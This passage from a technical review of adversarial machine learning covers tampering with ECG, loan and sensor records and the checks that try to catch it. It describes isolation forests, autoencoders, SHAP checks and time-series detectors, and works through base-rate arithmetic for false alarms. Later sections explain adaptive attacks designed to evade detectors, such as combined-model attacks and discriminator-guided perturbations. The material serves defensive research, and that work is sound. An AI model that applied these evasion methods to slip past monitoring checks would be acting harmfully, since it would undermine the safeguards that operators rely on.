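Perturbations are easier to spot when the original is shown alongside, because the viewer can look for a difference without knowing what a normal record looks like. Han and colleagues' clinicians could see the original when they scored 62%, so they would probably do worse with single traces. Hospitals may have a patient's earlier recordings, but these are only a partial substitute. Chen and colleagues point out that heart traces are often as individual as fingerprints. An earlier recording could therefore show that a trace came from someone else, but it is less help in detecting a small perturbation, which leaves the patient's own pattern largely intact.

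How a record is displayed also affects whether people notice a change to it. When Wang and colleagues changed one pixel of a photograph by 37.72%, the change was hard to see, but changing one plotted reading by the same percentage made an obvious spike.

A plot can also hide changes. Chen and colleagues' recordings have 300 readings per second, so a 30-second trace has 9,000 readings. On a screen 1,500 pixels wide, six readings share each column of pixels, and a fast, shallow zigzag may look like a slightly thicker line. If the viewer zooms in to two seconds, each reading gets more than two pixels and the zigzag may become visible. Few people would find it in a list of 9,000 numbers, though none of the studies compared plots with lists.

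Expertise doesn't always help people notice tampering. Han and colleagues argue that people resist small perturbations because they diagnose from coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats. This helps cardiologists reach the right diagnosis, but it may also lead them to ignore the altered part of the trace. In their test, the heart-rhythm specialist identified 65% of the smoothed traces and the other clinician 59%. Each judged only 100 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

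Even experts often disagree about unaltered ECG traces. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram* (Xiong, Lee and Chan, 2022) reports that manual diagnosis catches 91% of acute heart attacks but correctly clears only 51% of people who aren't having one. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024), which tests its own defence against Han and colleagues' smoothed attack, argues that even trained readers would struggle to detect tampering because the correct diagnosis is often ambiguous. A reader who thinks the model's answer looks wrong may suspect an ordinary model error or doubt their own reading.

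Ordinary noise also makes tampering harder to notice. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* notes that recording noise already leads both clinicians and software to make errors. A clinician who treated every unexplained ripple as tampering would reject many genuine recordings.

People often have little time to examine the data. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimated that their study took about 15 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per clip. Xiong and colleagues say clinicians should record and examine a suspected heart attack patient's trace within 10 minutes of first contact, which leaves little time to study faint ripples. Han and colleagues consider it impractical for clinicians to read all the recordings from smartwatches and other wearable monitors, so people might never see many altered traces.

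Attacks are probably much rarer in practice than in experiments. Thirty of Franzmeyer and colleagues' 42 clips showed an attack, as did 36 of the 48 traces that Chen and colleagues gave to cardiologists. If a reviewer saw 10,000 records, 10 of them altered, and performed as well as the students did against SA-MDP, they would flag about 8 of the altered records and about 3,400 of the genuine ones. Only about one flag in 420 would be correct. People might also become less attentive after hundreds of false alarms, which would lower the detection rate.

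## Automated checks and what they catch

Software can screen every record that reaches a model, including those that people don't have time to read. It can test each record against rules that genuine records obey, or use an anomaly detector fitted to genuine records. Either kind of check should be judged by both its detection rate and its false positive rate, because a check that flagged every record would catch every attack but also flag every genuine record.

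### How four checks work

A rule check tests a row against each validity constraint and can report which one failed. It rejects the invented 2,800-mark loan with 34 payments of 40 marks, because the instalment doesn't match the amount and the duration. If the rules are right, there are no false positives. But the check passes any row that an attack has repaired to satisfy the rules, such as the same loan with the correct instalment.

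An isolation forest finds unusual rows without needing rules. The software picks a column at random and splits the rows at a random value between that column's lowest and highest. It repeats this until each row is alone, which completes one tree, then builds many more trees with different splits. Unusual rows end up alone after fewer splits than ordinary ones.

Take five loans of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 18,000 marks. The first cut falls between 5,000 and 18,000 with a probability of 13/16, which isolates the largest loan immediately. On average, isolating that loan takes 1.2 cuts, while isolating the 4,000-mark loan takes 3.4. The software converts these averages into scores:

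score = 2^(−cuts / c)

Here c is a standard estimate of the average number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 2.57 for five rows. The largest loan scores 0.72 and the 4,000-mark loan scores 0.40. The operator then sets a cut-off, usually so that a chosen share of genuine rows would score above it.

An isolation forest splits the data on one column at a time, so it finds extreme values more easily than unusual combinations of values. For example, an income of €30,000 and a loan of €9,000 may each be ordinary, even if people with that income rarely borrow that much.

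An autoencoder is better suited to mismatches. After training on genuine rows, it restores typical rows well and unusual ones badly, so the software flags a row if the restored version differs too much from the original. The one-number autoencoder described earlier can only produce an income of 30,000 + 10,000z euros with a loan of 6,000 + 2,000z. At best, it restores the mismatched applicant as an income of €37,500 and a loan of €7,500. With income in units of €10,000 and loans in units of €2,000, the reconstruction error is

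0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125

A common cut-off is the average error on genuine rows plus two standard deviations. If those errors average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the cut-off is 0.5, and the check flags any applicant whose error is higher.

A fourth check examines how the model reached its answer. SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, takes the difference between the model's score for a row and its average score, and divides that difference among the columns. In a linear model, a column's contribution is its weight times the difference between the row's value and the column's average.

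The first invented model computed 0.1 − 2 × duration − amount + 2 × age and rejected a 30-year-old who wanted to borrow 4,000 marks over 40 months. Suppose the average applicant is 40 and wants 4,000 marks over 25 months, and an attack shortens the 30-year-old's loan to 24 months.

| | Duration's contribution | Amount's contribution | Age's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
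| Original application | −0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Altered application | +0.02 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.02 |

A SHAP check records the lowest and highest contribution of each column among genuine rows, and flags a new row if any contribution is outside its column's range. If the youngest applicant on file is 20, age contributions go down to −0.40 and the altered row passes. But if the youngest applicant the model approved is 33, the lowest age contribution among approved applicants is −0.14. A check that uses only approved applicants then flags the altered row, even though the attack never changed the age.

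*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach class-specific anomaly detection. The method fits a separate detector to each class and checks each row with the detector for the class the model predicted. The reasoning is that an altered row often still resembles its original class, so it may look out of place in the new one. But the check would also flag a genuine 30-year-old who wanted a 24-month loan.

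### Seven attacks on four tree models

Itzhakev and colleagues used three datasets. The attacker could change 109 of the 115 columns in the data on 4,971 Twitter users (some of them hateful), 45 of the 74 columns in the data on 83,978 intensive-care patients, and 9 of the 23 columns in the data on 54,825 video streams. The target models were XGBoost, LightGBM, a third gradient-boosting model and a random forest.

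Two of the seven attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, query the target model repeatedly. The other five change a few columns at a time until a neural-network surrogate gives a wrong answer, then send each altered row to the target only once. One of these five picks the columns at random, and the other four use a tree model trained by the attacker to pick the most important columns.

All seven attacks kept values within their ranges and did not change fixed columns. On the intensive-care data, they also used regression to repair four dependent columns. A simple rule check would therefore probably have caught few of the altered rows.

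The researchers fitted an autoencoder to each class and used the cut-off of two standard deviations. This gave false positive rates between 0.07% and 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class. They adjusted the isolation forests to match these rates. The table gives the range across the four target models. The detection rates are approximate because the paper shows them mainly in a chart.

| Dataset | Attack | Fooled the model | Caught by isolation forest | Caught by autoencoder |
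|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Boundary Attack | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | 100% | 50% or less | 50% or less |
| Twitter | Surrogate, random columns | 3–14% | 14–29% | 20–40% |
| Twitter | Surrogate, important columns | 20–86% | 0–20% | 0–25% |
| Intensive care | Boundary Attack | 99–100% | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care | HopSkipJump | 98–99% | 20–30% | mostly under 15% |
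| Intensive care | Surrogate, random columns | 8–21% | 50–65% | low |
| Intensive care | Surrogate, important columns | 16–49% | under 30% | under 30% |
| Video | Boundary Attack | 66–83% | up to 25% | lower |
| Video | HopSkipJump | 50–68% | under 25% | lower |
| Video | Surrogate, all five | about 50% | near 0% | near 0% |

The isolation forest caught nearly every row from the Boundary Attack on two datasets, but it missed most rows from the surrogate attacks that chose important columns. One likely reason is that the surrogate attacks altered far fewer columns, about 7 per record on the Twitter data compared with about 103 for the query attacks. HopSkipJump also altered many columns, but generally by smaller amounts than the Boundary Attack, which may be why its rows were harder to catch.

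Itzhakev and colleagues calculated these detection rates only on altered rows that fooled the model, reasoning that failed attempts do no harm. But an attacker's overall chance of success also depends on how often attempts fail. On the intensive-care data, HopSkipJump fooled the models at least 98% of the time and the isolation forest caught 20% to 30% of those rows, so about 70 to 80 of every 100 attempts both fooled the model and escaped detection. The surrogate attacks fooled the models at most 49% of the time, so they would do both in at most 49 of every 100 attempts, even if the check missed every row.

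The Twitter data show the opposite result. Against the gradient-boosting model, the surrogate attack guided by XGBoost succeeded 82% of the time and almost always escaped both detectors. HopSkipJump always succeeded, but the detectors caught about half of its rows.

HopSkipJump also needed about 120,000 queries per row on these two datasets. An operator who limits or counts queries could stop it without examining the rows, whereas a surrogate attack sends the target only one query per row.

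### Why the detection rates are hard to compare

The video data had the lowest detection rates, but also the strictest cut-offs, with false positive rates of 0.07% for one class and 1.45% for the other. On the intensive-care data, both false positive rates were above 3%. A looser cut-off would have caught more altered video records, though the published figures don't show how many.

Something similar may have happened in the Twitter data. The autoencoder caught Boundary Attack rows in only one of the two classes. Its false positive rate was 4.99% for that class and 0.73% for the other.

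The autoencoder's design may also have hurt its performance. Its middle layer had 64 units on every dataset, but a video record has only 23 columns, so the network didn't have to compress these records and could in principle learn to copy any of them, altered or not. It may not have learned to do this, since it trained for only ten passes through the data. Still, it would be risky to conclude from this test that autoencoders work badly on tables.

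Data preparation probably affected the results too. The researchers removed outliers from all three datasets, so the detectors may not have been tested on the genuine records most likely to cause false alarms. They also kept only one column from each group with a correlation above 90%, a common practice that removes the pairs of columns in which a mismatch would be easiest to see.

Some of the percentages are based on very few records. The Twitter test set had 182 records, and the attack with randomly chosen columns fooled the random forest on only five of them (2.7%), so a detection rate of 100% for that attack means that all five were detected.

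### Comparing a row with the class the model chose

The SHAP check sometimes caught what the other detectors missed. When the surrogate attack guided by XGBoost targeted the gradient-boosting model on the video data, the isolation forest and the autoencoder caught almost nothing, but the SHAP check flagged 90.3% of the rows. (The paper's text attributes this figure to the attack guided by LightGBM, but its table lists it under XGBoost.)

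The SHAP check's detection rate depended heavily on the target model. It flagged only 0.6% of successful rows from the same attack when the target was LightGBM. On the Twitter data, it caught 26.4% of Boundary Attack rows against XGBoost, while the isolation forest caught all of them.

Itzhakev and colleagues then compared class-specific SHAP ranges with ranges from all genuine rows. They didn't make this comparison for the isolation forest or the autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of altered rows that each version flagged in nine of the 84 cases.

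| Dataset | Target model | Attack | All genuine rows | Chosen class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Random forest | Boundary Attack | 0.0 | 66.6 |
| Video | Random forest | HopSkipJump | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Video | Random forest | Surrogate, random columns | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Video | XGBoost | Boundary Attack | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| Video | Gradient boosting | Surrogate, XGBoost importance | 90.2 | 90.3 |
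| Intensive care | Gradient boosting | Boundary Attack | 8.4 | 29.0 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | Boundary Attack | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Twitter | XGBoost | HopSkipJump | 6.6 | 67.6 |
| Twitter | Gradient boosting | Surrogate, LightGBM importance | 100.0 | 81.2 |

The class-specific version caught more in 69 cases, the same in 6 and less in 9. On the intensive-care data it never did worse, but the gains were mostly small, and it never flagged more than 29% of the altered rows.

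The nine losses shouldn't be possible. The range for all genuine rows includes the range for each class, so a contribution outside the overall range must also be outside the class range. The class-specific check should therefore flag every row the standard check flags, and often more.

One explanation is that the two versions weren't always tested on the same rows. For the attack that fooled the random forest on five Twitter records, any detection rate on those records must be a multiple of 20%. The class-specific rate is 100%, but the standard rate is 62.6%, which matches 114 of the full 182 records. If so, at least some of the reported gains and losses come from comparing different sets of rows.

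The comparison also lists no false positive rates, which matter here because narrower ranges catch more genuine rows as well. We can make a rough estimate. If a range comes from n genuine rows, the chance that a new genuine value falls outside it is about 2/(n + 1). The smaller Twitter class has about 408 training records, so the chance is about 0.5% per column. With 115 independent columns, the chance that at least one is outside its range would be

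1 − (1 − 2/409)^115 ≈ 43%

The real rate is probably lower, because columns overlap in what they measure and tree models often give many rows the same contribution. For the smaller intensive-care class, with about 5,900 training records and 74 columns, the same estimate is only 2.5%. This difference may partly explain why the SHAP check flagged far more altered rows on the Twitter data than on the intensive-care data.

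### Coarser inputs

Another check, feature squeezing, rounds the input to coarser values, runs the target model on the original and rounded versions, and flags the input if the answers differ. Many attacks stop just past the point where the model's answer changes, so a small disturbance such as rounding can change it back.

The model approved the repaired loan from earlier, 2,400 marks over 32 months with payments of 75 marks, with a score of +0.015. If the software rounds the duration to whole years and the amount to the nearest 500 marks, the score drops to −0.07 and the model refuses the loan, so the check flags it. The model refuses the original application with or without rounding, so the check does not flag that one. A genuine applicant with a score near zero could easily trigger the same alarm, and an attacker could avoid it by pushing the score further above zero.

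Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, tested several detection methods on electric-vehicle charging records and clean-room sensor readings. They report that existing methods fail when the detector works without knowledge of the model or the attack. Detection improved significantly when they trained with a small set of lightly altered examples, though the defender must first produce these examples.

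They left out methods that compare the input's distribution with that of the training data, because sensors drift and conditions change, so a detector fitted in winter might flag ordinary summer readings.

### Detectors for time-series classifiers

*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, by Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, describes a detector from 2020 that looks for the kind of irregularity a sign-step attack leaves in a smooth series. It computes measures of complexity and chaos for genuine series, then fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around typical values. It classifies any new series outside the boundary as altered. Tests on FGSM and BIM used the 85 UCR datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had attacked. The detector's best accuracy was 97%, and it produced no usable measurements on 13 datasets.

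Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar replaced these measures with a recurrence plot, a square grid that shows the difference between every pair of readings:

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

This is the part of the grid for readings 4 to 7 of the pump trace, before and after the FGSM step:

| | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 | Reading 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 4 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.2 |
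| Reading 5 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Reading 6 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Reading 7 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 |

The original trace gives a smooth pattern, while the altered one has isolated jumps. The software treats the grid as an image and makes two more versions, one meant to suppress small spots and the other to amplify them. The three versions should have similar statistics if the series is genuine and different statistics if it has been altered. The software summarises each version with two numbers and passes all six to a one-class support vector machine.

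The new detector worked on all 85 datasets and ranked above the 2020 detector against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a momentum version of BIM. The paper reports these results as average ranks, which don't show how many altered series either detector caught. Both detectors used a setting that treats about a tenth of genuine training series as outliers, so their false positive rates may be around 10%.

It was also 3.65 times as fast on average, but it was slower on the longest series because the grid grows with the square of the series' length.

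Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also added random noise to genuine series from two datasets and found that the noisy series formed a group separate from the genuine and attacked ones. They take this as evidence that the method can distinguish noise from an attack. But the detector learns only what genuine series look like, so it would probably flag the noisy ones too. A hospital that replaced its recorder with a noisier one might then get an alarm for nearly every patient.

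The 2020 and 2023 tests both assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, so neither detector was tested against an adaptive attack.

### Detectors for language-model forecasters

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues published a detector that relies on the fact that forecasting models such as TimeGPT accept inputs of different lengths. It splits an input into shorter ones, for example by separating the odd-numbered readings from the even-numbered ones, then gets a forecast from each and calculates how strongly the forecasts correlate. Forecasts from the parts of a genuine input should agree, but a perturbation designed for the full input should affect the parts differently.

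The defender sets the cut-off using only genuine inputs, so doesn't need examples of attacks. The tests used electricity data and the query attack by Liu and colleagues. The table gives the range of results across three datasets and, for TimeGPT, across several ways of shortening the input.

| Forecaster | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 92.7–100% | 0–5.2% |
| TimeLLM | 91.3–99.1% | 1.0–7.2% |
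| TimesFM | 98.1–100% | 0–3.9% |

The detector also caught at least 99% of inputs altered by FGSM, BIM and PGD in a white-box test on TimesFM, with a false positive rate of 3.9%.

False positives were often more common than the 0.7% to 1.5% that Ma and colleagues had planned for, partly because of how they set the cut-off. They used the second-lowest similarity among the genuine inputs, so with 66 inputs, for example, one (1.5%) fell below it. But a new genuine input has a 2 in 67 chance (3%) of falling below that value. The test inputs also came from later in the series, when demand may have changed.

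Correlation may not be the best way to compare the forecasts, because it ignores their level. Forecasts of 50, 52 and 54 megawatts correlate perfectly with forecasts of 60, 62 and 64. In one test on TimesFM, when the researchers measured the distance between forecasts instead, missed attacks fell from 6.8% to 1.0% and false positives fell from 1.0% to zero.

Smooth perturbations could be harder to detect. If an attack raises every reading by the same amount, the odd and even readings change in the same way, and their forecasts may still agree. MI-TGAM can produce this kind of shift, but the tests didn't include it.

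Ma and colleagues tested the detector against what they call an adaptive attack, which alters only 40% of the readings. The detector caught 99.0% of those inputs, compared with 98.1% when the attack altered all the readings. But as they describe it, the attack isn't designed to make the shortened inputs give similar forecasts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who designs around the check.

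Shi and colleagues instead train their 2026 detector on examples of attacks. It gets some of its evidence by hiding the later part of the input, having the forecaster predict it from the earlier part, and immediately comparing the prediction with the hidden readings. Six small networks assess different evidence, such as the forecast's shape, its errors and the time of day, and a seventh combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the input. Training rewards the whole group for avoiding bad forecasts and penalises missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

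The results are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The test data seem to contain equal numbers of genuine and altered inputs. If so, a check that flagged every input would score 0.67.

| Attack | Dataset | Best version with TimesFM | Best version with TimeLLM | TimeGPT's own anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' query attack | Regional demand (NI) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
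| Liu and colleagues' query attack | Romanian demand (HECP) | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Liu and colleagues' query attack | Individual customers | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| GenIAS | Regional demand (NI) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| GenIAS | Romanian demand (HECP) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| GenIAS | Individual customers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

GenIAS generates realistic anomalies but wasn't designed to mislead a forecaster. TimeGPT's built-in check, which flags readings outside a predicted range, did worse here than flagging everything would have. The scores of 0.79 are only 0.12 above what flagging everything would score.

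In a separate comparison, the best version of the team of networks caught 96.2% of altered inputs, with a false positive rate of 2.2%. An ordinary neural network trained on the same kinds of evidence caught 94.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.4%. Most of the performance seems to come from the evidence and the labelled examples, and the team of networks adds a little.

The labelled examples came from the same two attacks as the test inputs, so the scores don't show how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar attack. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker may know how the defence works, but neither attack uses that knowledge. So these tests include no attack optimised against any of the four time-series detectors.

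### How many alarms are real

Rare attacks cause the same problem for automated checks as for human reviewers. Let p be the share of inputs that are altered, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 100 of them altered, and its check catches 25% of the altered applications with a false positive rate of 5%. These rates are similar to those for an isolation forest against the more detectable surrogate attacks. The check flags 25 altered applications and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so only 25 of its 5,020 alarms are correct. It misses the other 75 altered applications.

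The next table repeats the calculation with other rates from this section, again with 100 altered inputs in 100,000.

| Case | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's check | 25% | 5% | 25 | 4,995 | 1 in 201 |
| Isolation forest, Boundary Attack, intensive care | 96% | 3.6% | 96 | 3,596 | 1 in 38 |
| Ma and colleagues, PGD on TimesFM | 99% | 3.9% | 99 | 3,896 | 1 in 40 |
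| Shi and colleagues, best version | 96.2% | 2.2% | 96 | 2,198 | 1 in 24 |

With attacks this rare and a false positive rate of 5%, even a detector that catches almost every attack raises far more false alarms than correct ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.025% for half of the bank's alarms to be correct.

Itzhakev and colleagues recommend monitoring both the row's values and the SHAP contributions, since each can reveal attacks that the other misses, but this also adds false alarms. If the bank had two independent checks with the same rates and investigated any row that either one flagged, it would catch 44 altered rows instead of 25, with 9,740 false alarms. Investigating only rows that both flagged would reduce the false alarms to 250 but catch only 6 altered rows.

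Whether a false positive rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking 4,995 honest applicants for another payslip is a nuisance, but refusing their loans would be much worse. Rule checks are useful because a correct rule produces no false alarms, however rare attacks are.

An operator can also try to detect that an attack is under way without identifying the altered rows. Biczyk and Wawrowski (2023), in *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data*, build an approximation of the target model and track diagnostic measures calculated from it over time. They tested three attacks and consider the approach promising. It should work best when many altered rows arrive together. If the bank's 100 altered applications were spread evenly over a year, they would make up one row in a thousand and might barely change the measures, but if they all arrived on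 one afternoon, the change could be obvious.

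## Attackers who take the check into account

Nearly all the detection rates reported so far come from attacks designed to fool the target model and nothing else. An attacker who knows about a check can look for an altered input that fools the model and also passes the check. If A is the detector's score for an input and τ is its cut-off, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and A(x + δ) ≤ τ

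Take the trace from the faulty pump again, and suppose a monitoring system flags any trace with a roughness above 0.02.

| Trace | Model's score | Label | Largest change | Roughness | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.28 | Faulty | none | 0.004 | No |
| FGSM step | +0.09 | Healthy | 0.10 | 0.049 | Yes |
| First six readings raised by 0.22 | +0.006 | Healthy | 0.22 | 0.015 | No |

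The check easily catches the FGSM trace but passes the third trace, which also gets a "healthy" label. A test that used only FGSM would miss this failure and make the check look excellent. A detection rate measures how often a check flags the altered inputs that a particular attack produced, so a high rate doesn't show that the check would catch other altered inputs.

The check still helps here, because the change that evades it is more than twice as large as the FGSM step. Even a detector that an attacker can always evade may therefore make the attack easier to notice or push it over the perturbation budget.

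### Ten image detectors, re-examined

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much better adaptive attacks can evade detection than unaware ones. They re-examined ten image-based detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about it, including its trained weights. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector.

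The table shows results for five of the detectors. The last two columns give the average L2 size of the change needed to fool the classifier alone, and to both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Change, classifier alone | Change, classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" class in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
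| Separate neural network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Repeated runs of a randomised classifier | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | Digits | 80% (corrected) | 2.05 | No increase |

The first detector caught 98.5% of altered digits from an unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. The third detector did badly even against an unaware attacker, because its 81% detection rate came with a false positive rate of 28%. It had caught 99% of images from weaker attacks such as FGSM.

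For the separate neural network, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one model with an extra class for altered images. The extra class's score is

(detector's output + 1) × highest score of any ordinary class

A positive output from the detector means that it classifies the image as altered. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 5. A detector output of +0.2 gives the extra class a score of 6, so the combined model chooses it, while an output of −0.2 gives it a score of 4, so the model chooses the highest-scoring ordinary class. An image that the combined model puts in the attacker's chosen class must therefore fool the classifier and pass the detector. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack can then search for such an image without being modified to handle the detector.

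The attacker's objective has to suit the detector. The randomised classifier switches off some of its units at random in each run, and the detector flags images whose answers vary too much between runs. Carlini and Wagner first tried the same kind of combined model, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. That result alone would have made the detector look fairly robust, but the search had not worked properly because the two parts of the objective differed too much in scale. They then searched for images that many random versions of the classifier would all misclassify in the same way, and 98% of attempts succeeded.

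Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One looked for patterns that barely appear in genuine images of digits. It worked because the pixels at the edge of a genuine digit image are nearly always zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. An attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. The method found no difference between genuine and altered photographs, which have no blank border.

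Another detector used the classifier's last hidden layer to measure how typical an image was. On photographs, it rated the altered version as more typical than the original 80% of the time. It worked better on digits, where evading it took an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much. In one experiment on digits, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the first detector on half the data, attacked the copy, and tested the altered digits on a version trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as against an undefended classifier, and the average change grew only from 5.1 to 5.3.

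The study shows that a high detection rate against attackers who are unaware of a detector is poor evidence of how it will do against attackers who take it into account. It doesn't prove that detectors for tables and time series fail in the same way. A loan application has far fewer values to adjust than a photograph, so an attacker may find far fewer rows that satisfy both conditions. The results also differed between digits and photographs, which shows how much they depend on the data.

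Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every detector with a strong attack aimed at the detector itself, and reporting its detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Few defences for tables have been tested this way, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found only limited evaluation of attacks against defences in their review. One defence they describe adds engineered constraints to the data. Genuine rows satisfy these automatically, while altered rows probably break them if the attacker hasn't accounted for them. An attacker who knew the constraints could add them to the rules the attack has to obey.

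An isolation forest, like a tree-based classifier, gives an attack no useful gradient, but this doesn't make it robust. An evolutionary search such as MOEVA, which needs no gradient, could add the detector's score to its objectives.

### Training a detector on attacks aimed at it

A defender can also include adaptive attacks in the detector's training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, do this for images. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on altered images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier too. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. The detector's score is

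A(x) = 1 − verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose

If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. For each class, the cut-off is a score that 5% of genuine images exceed.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and verifier together. The table shows the share of successful altered images that got past the detector.

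| Dataset | PGD, each pixel changed by at most 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

The verifier missed more than half of the PGD images, even though it had trained on PGD. Against the other attack, it did very badly on two datasets. A cut-off that flagged 5% of genuine CIFAR-10 photographs flagged only 2.7% of the altered ones, even though the altered photographs tended to get higher scores.

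The two attacks' different budgets may explain why STL-10 did so much better. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so the second attack's limit of 3 is much looser than the first's. A full-size STL-10 image has 27,648 values, and the same change to each gives a distance of 5.2, so the second attack's limit is tighter.

This test is still more useful than one with attacks that ignore the detector, because it gives the defender a figure to plan with. *USAD* (2026), which presents another image detector, also tests it against PGD optimized to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's statistic at the same time.

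### Hiding a time series from a discriminator

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, applied the same idea to time-series classifiers. They first train a discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability that a series has been altered. Training starts with heavily altered series, which are easy to recognise. Each time the discriminator's accuracy exceeds 90%, they reduce the attack's strength by a fifth and train the discriminator again.

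The attack then freezes the discriminator and takes repeated FGSM steps to raise the sum

L(f(x), y) − α log D(x)

The first term grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The second grows as the discriminator becomes more confident that the series is genuine, and α sets its weight. Suppose the attack could produce either of these two series:

| Series | Classifier's loss | D(x) | Sum when α = 0.1 | Sum when α = 1 |
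|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Smooth | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 3.50 |

With a small α, the jagged series has the higher sum, although the discriminator gives a 90% probability that it's altered. With a larger α, the smooth series has the higher sum, even though it misleads the classifier less. A second version of the attack uses the harmonic mean of the two losses, so the attacker doesn't have to choose α.

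Sokerin and colleagues measured the results with F1 scores, which equal 1 for perfect answers:

efficiency = 1 − F1 of the classifier on the altered series

concealability = 1 − F1 of the discriminator

An attack has high efficiency if the classifier gets most labels wrong, and high concealability if the discriminator fails to recognise the altered series. These are the averages over six UCR datasets and four types of classifier:

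| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth Gradient Method | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| With discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| With discriminator, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

Adding the discriminator to the sum raised concealability from 0.239 to 0.878 but lowered efficiency from 0.861 to 0.744. If the discriminator raised no false alarms, the concealability scores would mean that the detection rate fell from roughly 61% to 7%.

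However, the discriminator that scored the attack was the one the attack had optimised against. The result is a fair measure of how that detector does against an attacker with full access to it, but it is weak evidence about other detectors. A rule on roughness, or even a second discriminator trained from a different starting point, might still catch the altered series. The Smooth Gradient Method, which Pialla and colleagues designed to avoid jagged changes, was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it never had access to the discriminator.

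Nobody tested whether people would notice the changes. The paper calls the attack hard for a human to detect, but its evidence is example plots in which the new series have fewer visible artefacts. The formula for the FGSM version also does not limit the total change. Forty steps of 0.03, for example, could move a reading by 1.2, and a smooth change of that size could be obvious to someone who knows the usual level.

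Sokerin and colleagues' selection method also favours the sum. For each attack, they tried various settings and kept the iteration that best balanced efficiency and concealability. They tried six values of α for the sum at each step size, while the ordinary attack has no α. But the harmonic version has no α either and still reached 0.800, so the extra settings can't account for most of the gain.

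Sometimes the discriminator also missed attacks that didn't use the new objective. On the coffee data, ordinary iterative FGSM scored perfectly on both efficiency and concealability against one classifier, which means the discriminator caught none of the altered series. It had trained on ten-step attacks, while the test attacks generally ran for at least 40 steps, so it may not have recognised the larger changes.

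The method worked poorly with the query attack SimBA, which also needed too many iterations with some classifiers. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that SimBA's changes are too random for the discriminator to find a pattern in them and guide the attack away from it. This failure shouldn't reassure defenders much, because a discriminator that can't learn what SimBA's changes look like also detects them poorly.

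### Errors that fit the equations

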